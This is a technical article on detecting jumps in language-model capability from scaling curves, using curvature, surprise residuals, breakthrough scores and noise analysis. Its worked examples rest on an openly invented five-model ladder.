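# Curvature, surprise residuals and phase-transition measures as signals of jumps in AI capability

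## Scaling curves and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. They track the results on scaling curves, which plot some measure of a model's performance against its scale. Some of these curves are smooth enough to extrapolate. Others stay flat while scale grows a hundredfold or more, then climb steeply, and people call the climb a jump, a breakthrough or an emergent ability. Curvature, surprise residuals and phase-transition measures are meant to quantify such jumps, ideally early enough to be useful.

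### Compute, ladders and loss

The usual horizontal axis is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nobody counts them one by one. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much computation and so adds four more operations. The formula leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors.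 It also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this part was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues trained.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a model with 13.2 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, which took a little under 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest model in the paper had 190 million parameters and was trained on 3.8 billion tokens, using about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. With a range this wide, the small models would all be crowded against the left edge of an ordinary axis, so researchers plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten.

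The small models in that study form a model ladder, a set of models from one family, trained alike at increasing scale. Bhagia and colleagues used four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained each for four different lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. All sixteen shared an architecture and a data mixture with the two larger models whose scores they were meant to predict, and together they used less than 1% of the larger models' compute. The similarity matters because if the models on a curve also differ in their data or design, nobody can tell how much of a rise is due to scale. Even within a family, compute is an incomplete measure of scale, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can have the same C. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced N and D with compute alone, their curves fitted worse on every task.

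The smoothest thing to plot against compute is the loss. For language models this is the cross-entropy: take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take minus the logarithm, and average over a stretch of text. Lower is better. Over wide ranges the loss follows a power law,

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants and E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, for compute divided sensibly between model size and data. With that exponent a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Ten times the compute buys an 11% cut.

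Large increases in compute reduce loss only slightly, but they do so predictably, and developers have spent large sums relying on this. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes predicting GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law, with a minimum below which loss cannot fall, to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and reports that the final loss matched it closely.

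The law is still an observed regularity rather than a theorem. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is unclear why cross-entropy should fall as a power of scale. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats any such fit as a local description and warns that a small error in the floor E distorts the exponent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found many published laws hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable.

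### Scores that stay flat and then rise

Most people care more about whether a model can add, translate or write a working program than about its loss. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score such as the share of correct answers. Benchmark curves can look quite different from loss curves.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected some early cases of jumps in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. On three-digit addition, every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version reached 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher family showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. Models under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion model scored 60%.

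These curves are consistent with the smooth loss. The loss averages over a wide variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it, so performance on them can change fast while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a season. The comparison doesn't explain why the addition curve bends where it does, and they say it is unclear when and why such changes happen.

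The phrase "emergent abilities" got its standard meaning the same year. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They wrote that on a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and is well above random after it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks. GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Accuracy for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters).

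The thresholds for the same task differed by a factor of five, so a threshold depends on the model family and its training as much as on the task. Wei and colleagues made this point using 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's PaLM was above chance at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion were still near it. They suggest better data and design choices as likely reasons, though nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate them. The models are now old and three-digit sums are no longer a frontier task, but the definition is still the one academic papers use most, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

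### Three claims in one word

Wei and colleagues' account does more than describe the shape of a curve. It adds that extrapolation from smaller models could not have predicted the ability, and it describes the change as qualitative, borrowing the term "phase transition" from physics. Everyday talk of a "jump" runs the same claims together:

1. The score rises steeply.
2. The rise could not be predicted from smaller models.
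3. The larger model works in a new way.

These are different claims, they need different evidence, and each can be true when the other two are false.

Take steepness alone. Zhao gives a simple construction in which a model has some underlying score that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark reports only whether that score has passed a mark. Suppose the underlying score is 45 at 10^22 FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the pass mark is 60. The reported result is 0 for every model up to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and 1 for every model beyond it. No curve could be steeper. Yet anyone who knew the three numbers could have worked out the crossing point in advance, and nothing new happens inside the model when it gets there. (How many real jumps come about in this way is a long-running dispute over scoring rules.)

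A forecast can also fail without a sudden jump in capability. Bhagia and colleagues predicted their two large models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and both predictions were about 17% too low. They used a question format that registers progress across a wide range of model sizes, so a sudden jump isn't needed to explain the error. Noise is a more likely cause. Across their tasks, forecasts tended to be worse when the loss varied more between neighbouring checkpoints of one small model. A score that stalled where a scaling law predicted a gain would also be a surprise, even though the score didn't rise.

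Whether a result "could not be predicted" also depends on who is predicting and how. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, they missed by more than 30 points on average. When they first predicted the loss on the correct answers and then converted that loss into accuracy, using the same ladder and the same tasks, the average miss fell to about 4 points.

Experts can also misjudge what scaling will achieve. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers wondered whether the architecture or the training objective was the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later rose above chance at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.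 It seems fair to say that nobody predicted this, but the stronger claim that nobody could have predicted it is much harder to establish.

Finally, a network can start working in a new way without this showing up in the curve. Zhao describes a toy model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, each of them suddenly, starting with those needed most often in text. The loss is then roughly the summed frequency of the skills still missing. If a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, learning it lowers the loss by about 0.0001. With many such skills, the loss falls smoothly and predictably while the network keeps gaining new abilities. The model is hypothetical and does not report observations of real networks, but it shows that a smooth curve is no evidence against internal change.

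Berti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the older study of emergence in physics and biology, that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Following a 2025 proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they ask for a compact internal mechanism that tracks the ability, changes the behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. A benchmark curve, however finely measured, can't show whether a model has such a mechanism. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against this standard.

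### A ladder of five invented models

Real ladders have noise, gaps and quirks of training, which make it hard to see what a measure is responding to. The later calculations therefore all use an invented ladder in which every number is known. Its five models run from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, each with ten times the compute of the one before. At the common recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest would have about 0.9 billion parameters and the largest about 90 billion.

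The probability that a model gets a single token right rises with model size. The models are also given a task with a ten-token answer, which earns credit only if all ten tokens are right. If each token is equally likely to be right, independently of the others, a model's expected score on this task is its single-token probability raised to the tenth power. The smallest model has a single-token probability of 0.50, so it scores 0.50^10, or about 0.001.

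| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token being right | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Score on the ten-token task | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.539 |

Rows like these give three kinds of measure. Curvature is the second derivative of the score with respect to log compute, and it is positive where each tenfold increase in compute brings a larger gain than the last. The surprise residual is a model's observed score minus the score predicted by a scaling law fitted without that model, divided by the standard error of the prediction. The third kind includes steepness, which is the gain per tenfold increase in compute, and measures that researchers have borrowed from the physics of phase transitions such as the freezing of water.

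These measures would be useful mainly as a warning. A developer deciding whether to train its next model would want to know if that model will be able to do something the current one can't, especially something dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues note that addition, one of their examples, is harmless, but that a harmful ability could appear in the same way, and that tests on smaller models would not have found it.

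Such a warning has to come from existing models that aren't too much smaller than the target. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of the rate at which models solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when they drew on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. On the invented ladder, a developer who has trained four models and is considering the fifth is well inside that range, because the next run will use ten times as much compute as the last. The four models scored 0.001, 0.013, 0.083 and 0.279.

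## Curvature, the second derivative of a score against log compute

Across the first four models on the invented ladder, successive tenfold increases in compute raised the ten-token score by 0.012, 0.070 and 0.195. Curvature measures how quickly these gains grow, and the hope is that it becomes large before the score does.

### From three scores to a second derivative

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute and y the score. One unit of x is a decade, a tenfold increase in compute. The first derivative y′ is the slope, in score per decade, and the second derivative y″ is the curvature, in score per decade squared. Curvature is negative where the gain per decade shrinks and zero along a straight line.

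For a loss, the sign of the curvature has the opposite meaning, because lower is better. The power law for loss has positive curvature everywhere, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Total loss is also a poor place to look for jumps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, most transitions during training are too small to show up in the derivative of the loss curve.

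Developers have a handful of models rather than a continuous curve, so they have to estimate y″ from differences. For three models spaced a decade apart, with scores y₁, y₂ and y₃, the curvature at the middle one is roughly the later gain minus the earlier gain:

y″ ≈ (y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁

When the models are spaced h decades of compute apart, the curvature is the result divided by h². Five models give three values, one for each model with a neighbour on both sides.

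Geometric curvature, the rate at which a drawn line turns, differs slightly from the second derivative and depends on how the axes are scaled. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (Jin, 2026) compares the two on the S-shaped curves that satellites record as vegetation turns green in spring. When the scaling of the axes changed, a landmark based on geometric curvature moved from 9.2% of the total rise to 2.9%, while the same landmark based on ordinary derivatives did not move. This is a good reason to use the second derivative.

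### The same models on different scales

The table gives the curvature of both scores on the invented ladder, computed from unrounded values. The last two rows use the log-odds of each score y, ln(y/(1 − y)), a common alternative scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1.

| Curvature at the model with | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token accuracy | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
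| Ten-token score | +0.057 | +0.125 | +0.065 |
| Log-odds of one-token accuracy | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Log-odds of ten-token score | −0.74 | −0.45 | −0.34 |

The models are the same in every row. Their one-token accuracy decelerates and their ten-token score accelerates, and switching to log-odds reverses both.

The chain rule explains this. If g is the function that converts one score into another, then

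g(y)″ = g′(y)·y″ + g″(y)·(y′)²

The first term carries over the curvature of the original score. The second comes from the bend in g itself and grows with the square of y's slope. For the ten-token task, g is y¹⁰, which bends sharply upwards. For the 10^22 model, y is 0.78, its slope is about 0.115 per decade and its curvature is −0.03. The first term is then 1.07 × (−0.03), or −0.03, and the second is 12.3 × 0.115², or +0.16. Their sum is +0.13, close to the +0.125 in the table, which differs slightly because it compares models a whole decade apart. All of the acceleration comes from the scoring formula, whose effect outweighs a slowdown in the underlying accuracy.

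Three-token answers are long enough to flip the sign. The curvature at the same model would be −0.020 with two-token answers and +0.007 with three-token answers.

Rescaling the scores can remove curvature entirely. If y = f(x), where f is smooth and strictly rising, then applying the inverse of f to the scores gives f⁻¹(y) = x, a straight line. The new scale ranks the models in the same order. On the ladder, this means relabelling the five scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Applying another rising function after the inverse can produce any other rising shape, so an order-preserving change of scale can make the same five models appear to accelerate, decelerate or improve steadily.

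A milder version of this relabelling is standard. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes earlier work that models the log-odds of a benchmark error as a linear function of log compute. Where that model fits well, there is no curvature on the log-odds scale, even if the rise in raw accuracy looks sudden.

So the sign of a curvature is meaningful only when there is an independent reason to care about the scale. For example, if a customer pays for each complete ten-token answer and nothing for a partial one, the ten-token score is proportional to revenue, and when the score accelerates, so does revenue. That acceleration is still poor evidence that the network has begun to learn faster. Zhao includes the scoring function in the definition of an ability, along with the sequence of models and the distribution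 of tasks, so under that definition curvature is a property of the ability as scored.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes an "acceleration gate" for self-improving AI systems. A system passes if the second derivative of its rescaled capability is at least zero with 95% probability. Because raw scores are compressed near their ceiling, he offers two scales as defensible, log-odds and −ln(1 − y). For the ten-token score, these give curvatures of opposite sign at every model on the ladder. The score decelerates in log-odds, as the table shows, but its curvature on the other scale is +0.06, +0.17 and +0.21. A gate of this kind therefore needs a single scale, chosen before anyone sees the data.

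Chojecki also takes the derivative with respect to cumulative resources rather than their logarithm, and the horizontal axis matters as much as the vertical one. Between the 10^21 and 10^22 models, the ten-token score gains 0.070 for an extra 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The next step gains 0.195 but takes ten times as much extra compute, so the gain per operation falls by a factor of 3.6. The score therefore accelerates against log compute but decelerates against plain compute. Conversely, a score that rises in direct proportion to compute is a straight line on a plain axis but curves sharply upward on a logarithmic one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the transitions Wei and colleagues reported appeared after they put training compute on a log scale. The log axis is still a sensible choice for developers who plan their budgets in multiples.

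### How much warning the peak gives

Once a scale is chosen, how early curvature signals a coming rise depends on the shape of the curve. The curve is usually assumed to be logistic, which means it is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling. This assumption has some empirical support. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted saturating S-curves of this general kind to the upper range of scores that about 7,000 model checkpoints reached at a given pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the fits carried over to later releases with a coverage error below 2%.

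For a score running from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at x = b, the logistic curve is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − b)))

where k sets the steepness. Its slope is k·y(1 − y), which is greatest at y = 0.5. Its curvature is k²·y(1 − y)(1 − 2y), which is positive all the way up to the midpoint and negative beyond it. The curvature peaks where 1 − 6y + 6y² = 0, at y = (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.21. Jin gives the same landmark for vegetation, at 21.13% of the rise.

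Solving the logistic formula for x shows that this peak comes ln((1 − 0.211)/0.211)/k = 1.32/k decades before the steepest point. With k = 2, the lead is 0.66 decades, so the peak comes at about 4.6 times less compute. More abrupt jumps give less warning, since this factor falls from 21 at k = 1 to 2.1 at k = 4.

Calling the curvature peak an early warning seems a stretch. By the time curvature peaks, the score is 0.21 and the slope has already reached two thirds of its maximum. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, the equivalent score is 41%. Both scores are well above random, so by Wei and colleagues' definition the ability has already emerged. How useful the warning is depends on the level of performance that matters. The peak comes too late if an ability becomes dangerous when a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. But if it becomes dangerous at 90% reliability,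 the same curve with k = 2 needs another 57-fold increase in compute to reach that level, so the warning could be very useful.

Measuring curvature also reduces the lead, because a second difference at one compute level needs a model trained with more compute. With models a decade of compute apart and k = 2, the estimate centred on the peak uses a model 0.34 decades beyond the steepest point. On the ladder, the value at 10^22 FLOP requires the 10^23 model. Confirming that this value is the peak also requires the 10^24 model, which already scores 0.539.

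The developer deciding on that fifth model therefore has two curvature values, +0.057 and +0.125. If the latest curvature persists, the next gain will be 0.195 + 0.125 = 0.32, and the fifth model will score 0.60. A forecast that ignores curvature and repeats the last gain gives 0.47. The first forecast is 0.06 too high and the second is 0.065 too low, so on this ladder, knowing the curvature makes almost no difference to the size of the error.

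The third derivative, which measures how fast the curvature is changing, peaks earlier, at 9.2% of the rise. With k = 2, this peak comes at one-fourteenth of the compute at the steepest point. Phenologists use a nearby landmark to date the start of a growing season. Estimating the third derivative takes at least four models, and the estimate is even noisier than that of the curvature.

All these percentages assume a symmetric curve. Jin also studies an asymmetric family, made by raising the logistic curve to a power, and finds that the third-derivative landmark moves from 29% of the rise at a power of 0.25 to 3% at a power of 4. The ten-token task fits this family almost exactly, with a power of 10, because one-token accuracy on the ladder is close to logistic. For that power, Jin's formulas put the peak of the second derivative at a score of 0.089 instead of 0.21, which explains why the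 ladder's largest curvature falls at the model that scores 0.083. A developer who used 0.21 as the alarm level for every task would have set it too high for this one.

Curvature in the physics sense is a more promising candidate for a real precursor. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes a network's likely states as the low points of a function called the action. Before a continuous transition, the action flattens around the old state as its curvature there falls to zero, and fluctuations grow before the new ability is fully expressed. This curvature is defined in a theory of the network's internals, so it cannot be computed from benchmark scores alone.

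### Noise, spacing and too few models

Taking differences amplifies noise. If the three scores have independent errors with the same variance σ², the second difference y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ has variance σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ², because the middle score's coefficient of 2 is squared. The gain between two neighbouring scores has a variance of only 2σ².

σ is easy to estimate for a test with right-or-wrong answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 250 questions, the models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP have standard errors of 0.007, 0.017 and 0.028 on the ten-token task. The middle curvature is then 0.125 ± 0.046.

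That is 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the sign is fairly certain. The peak is uncertain, because the middle curvature exceeds the one after it by 0.060, with a standard error of 0.105. It would take about 3,000 questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. The slowdown in one-token accuracy is harder to detect than the acceleration it produces. On 250 single-token questions, the middle curvature of that accuracy is −0.03 ± 0.064.

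These figures assume that each model answers a separate set of questions. Models usually answer the same set and tend to get the same questions wrong, so the sampling errors in their scores partly cancel. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the second difference falls to 6σ²(1 − ρ). The scores on the ladder are too far apart for a high correlation. Even if the larger models correctly answered every question that a smaller model did, the error in the second difference would fall only from 0.046 to 0.032.

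Averaging many answers to each question also helps, because it removes the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, in paired comparisons, this noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, matching questions and averaging answers cut the standard error of a difference between two models from 6 percentage points to 1 or 2. Without matching and averaging, a second difference on HumanEval would have to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant for models scoring near 50%.

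Other problems make the simple formula too optimistic:

- Related questions carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in several languages, and by a factor of 3 on DROP, where many questions share a passage. With the MGSM factor, the ladder's middle curvature would be 0.125 ± 0.086.
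- The formula breaks down at very low scores, where emergence is supposed to begin. The smallest model on the ladder has a 78% chance of getting all 250 questions wrong, and the formula then reports a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.
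- Published error bars may leave out other sources of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Differences between training runs come on top of all this.

Using more models at once makes the curvature estimate much better. Chojecki recommends fitting a parabola to neighbouring points and taking the curvature from its squared term. A parabola fitted to all five models with equal weights gives 0.089 ± 0.011 for the ten-token score, again with 250 questions. This is a single average over four orders of magnitude of compute, so it is strong evidence that the score accelerates overall but doesn't show where.

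Spacing the models more closely can reveal a sharp bend that wider spacing would miss, but it also amplifies noise. Going from one decade of compute between models to half a decade cuts the divisor h² to a quarter, so the same noise in the scores causes four times the error in a three-point curvature.

Real families are rarely evenly spaced at all. Meta's Llama 2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For equal amounts of training text, that puts them 0.27 and 0.73 decades apart. Imagine a benchmark on which they improve along a perfectly straight line, from 0.300 to 0.354 to 0.500. The formula for even spacing returns a curvature of +0.09 where there is none. The correct version compares slopes instead of gains:

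y″ ≈ 2·[(y₃ − y₂)/h₂ − (y₂ − y₁)/h₁] / (h₁ + h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two spacings. This formula gives zero for the straight line, but dividing by the short gap magnifies the noise. With 250 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the curvature estimate is about 0.41 per squared decade, which is larger than the maximum curvature of a logistic curve with k = 2 (0.38).

According to Ruan and colleagues, most open model families offer only three to five sizes, and when five models are spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-curve can look like a discontinuity. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) predicts that the loss curve bends from an exponential fall to a slower power law, and sets out a statistical test for the bend. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot identify the bend, because it also has few model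 sizes, four per setting, and no separate estimate of the uncertainty in each run.

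## Steepness, local slopes and the breakthrough score

Measuring steepness takes two models, one fewer than measuring curvature. The local slope between neighbouring models is the gain in score divided by the distance between them in decades of compute. On the invented ladder, the ten-token score has local slopes of 0.012, 0.070, 0.195 and 0.260 per decade, and one-token accuracy has slopes of 0.15, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.06. An order-preserving rescaling of the score can flip the sign of curvature but not the sign of a slope. It can still change where the slope is steepest. For the same five models, the steepest step is the last one on the ten-token score and the first one on one-token accuracy.

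Noise also affects slope less than curvature. With 250 questions per model, the ten-token gain between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP is 0.195 ± 0.033, so the score clearly rose. But comparing the steepness of two neighbouring steps is a measurement of curvature and is just as noisy. The ladder's last step exceeds the one before by 0.065 ± 0.067, so it is unclear which of the two is steeper.

### Maximum slope and width

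With enough models, one can fit a curve and find its maximum slope. For a logistic curve, whose slope is k·y(1 − y), the maximum is k/4, or 0.5 per decade when k = 2. If guessing earns a share c of the marks, the curve rises only from c to 1, and its maximum slope falls to (1 − c)k/4. On a four-option test, where c = 0.25, this is 0.375 per decade when k = 2.

The width of the rise is the number of decades of compute over which the score goes from 10% to 90% of its climb. Those two points have log-odds of −ln 9 and +ln 9, and a logistic curve gains k in log-odds per decade, so the width is 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.4/k decades. For k = 2 this is 2.2 decades, roughly a 160-fold increase in compute. Width and maximum slope both depend on k, so they give the same information about a logistic curve, but the width doesn't change with the guessing rate, so it is better for comparing different tests.

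The spacing of the ladder limits how steep a curve can look. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a local slope above 1/h between models h decades apart. A logistic curve with k = 4 has a true maximum slope of 1.0 per decade, but models a decade apart show at most 0.76, and only 0.48 if one of them happens to sit at the midpoint. When a score goes from floor to ceiling inside a single gap, every sufficiently large k fits about equally well, and the data give only a lower bound on the steepness. (Fitted maximum slopes are also unstable on released checkpoints, as the comparison across model families will show.)

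### The breakthrough score

Most families have too few models for a good fit, and researchers have often used a cruder number that needs no fitting. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call it the emergence score:

B = sign(argmax y − argmin y) · (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here argmax and argmin are the positions of the highest and lowest scores on the ladder. The numerator is the range of scores, positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one and negative if it is smaller. The denominator is the size of a typical step in score between neighbouring models. If a curve is flat and then jumps, the typical step is tiny compared with the range, so B is large.

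*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula under the name "breakthroughness". Both papers credit it to Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced BIG-Bench. Zhao and colleagues also define a companion measure, linearity, which uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. The table shows both measures for sets of five scores.

| Five scores, smallest model first | Breakthrough score | Linearity |
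|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One-token accuracy on the ladder | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Ten-token score on the ladder | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Late climb: 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Single jump: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | infinite | 2 |

On a straight line every step is the same size, so the range is n − 1 steps and both numbers equal n − 1. The breakthrough score is nearly the same for the two ladder scores, and slightly lower for the accelerating one. The late climb is flat for three models and then rises sharply, which is close to Wei and colleagues' description of emergence, yet its breakthrough score is well below the straight line's. Half of its steps are zero and half are 0.5, so the median squared step is 0.125 and the "typical" step, its square root, is 0.35. The median is zero and the score infinite only when more than half of the steps are zero.

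The convention for the median also matters. With four steps, the formula averages the two middle squared steps. Using the median of the absolute steps instead, which sounds equivalent, would change the ladder's scores to 3.8 and 4.1 and reverse their order.

Linearity is better behaved. For scores that never fall, it ranges from √(n − 1) for a single jump to n − 1 for a straight line. Squaring it and dividing by the number of steps, n − 1, gives an effective number of steps over which the rise is spread. This number is 3.7 out of a possible 4 for one-token accuracy, 2.6 for the ten-token score and 1 for a single jump.

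Neither number depends on the order of the steps, as long as performance never falls. A curve that jumps at the second model and stays at the ceiling gets the same infinite breakthrough score as one that jumps only at the last model. Reversing the order of the ten-token gains would produce a curve that decelerates throughout, but its breakthrough score would still be 3.7. A high breakthrough score therefore indicates that a few steps account for most of the gain, and the local slopes show which ones.

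### Which models happen to be on the ladder

The breakthrough score depends on the number of models as well as the shape of the curve. Five models on a straight line score 4, while nine on the same line score 8. With only the first four models of the invented ladder, the ten-token task scores 4.0 and one-token accuracy scores 2.9, compared with 3 for a straight line. A developer who saw only those results might conclude that the measure works. When the fifth model is added, performance on the ten-token task makes its largest gain yet, but the task's breakthrough score falls to 3.7. One-token accuracy now scores 3.8, and both are below the straight line's new score of 4.

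The breakthrough score depends even more on where the models fall on the curve. For a steep logistic curve with k = 4 and five models a decade apart, the score is 2.9 if the middle model sits exactly at the curve's midpoint. It rises to 8.5 if the curve shifts by half a decade, so that the midpoint falls between two models. When a model sits at the midpoint, the score also falls as the curve gets steeper, from 3.9 for k = 1 to 3.5 for k = 2 and 2.9 for k = 4, which is a serious fault in a measure of abruptness.

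The formula doesn't include compute, so uneven spacing between models affects the result. When Schaeffer and colleagues studied GPT-3, OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The gaps between them are 0.57, 0.71 and 1.42 orders of magnitude. A task score that rose linearly with the logarithm of model size would get a breakthrough score of 3.8 on these models, compared with 3 on four evenly spaced models.

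Very high breakthrough scores depend mostly on noise in the flat part of the curve. Suppose the first four models on a ladder get almost nothing right and the fifth gets half the questions right. If the first four all get exactly zero, the breakthrough score is infinite. If they alternate between zero and one correct answer out of 250, it is about 125. Schaeffer and colleagues plot breakthrough scores for BIG-Bench tasks on an axis that runs to 600, a value that would take 601 models to reach if performance rose by equal steps. They used the score to screen combinations of task, metric and model family (their findings are part of the dispute over scoring rules), but they also wrote that it "only suggests emergence" and checked the results against hand-assigned labels.

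### One training run per size

Even a well-spaced ladder of model sizes usually has only one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task that requires writing out every number between two given ones. Training sequences had at most 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. They trained 250 models at each size, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. They computed the breakthrough score and linearity of each seed's curve. One seed produced a clear breakthrough, while another produced a nearly straight line.

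Their explanation is that runs of the same size fall into two clusters, one that has learned the general method and one that hasn't, so a curve jumps when models next to each other in size come from different clusters. On a similar addition task, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually with size, except between two and three layers, while the most common result jumped.

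This can easily produce a high breakthrough score. Suppose each run either fails and scores 0 or succeeds and scores 1, with success probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. The average over many runs rises in a straight line. But in a ladder with one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the scores jump once from 0 to 1 and stay there, which gives an infinite breakthrough score.

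Zhao and colleagues chose their two curves as the most extreme of hundreds, from tiny models trained on synthetic tasks, so the curves don't show how often this happens in practice. They also found the same clustering in a small public language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 versions of it, each with a different random reset of the final attention layer and output layer, and continued training them on a mixture that included 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near zero on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored at or above the 25% guessing rate. Repeating a frontier training run 80 times is too expensive, so for the largest models it is hard to know whether a steep step reflects scale or a lucky run.

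### Thresholds between neighbouring sizes

Another approach flags a jump when the difference in score between two neighbouring model sizes passes some threshold. A threshold on the raw gain tends to flag wide gaps in size. On the four GPT-3 sizes, a score climbing steadily by 0.15 per decade would gain 0.09 across the first gap and 0.21 across the last, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag a jump at the largest model. Dividing the gain by the width of the gap fixes this, but it makes abrupt jumps across wide gaps look less steep. A jump from 0 to 1 has a local slope of 1.75 per decade if it falls in the first gap and only 0.71 if it falls in the last.

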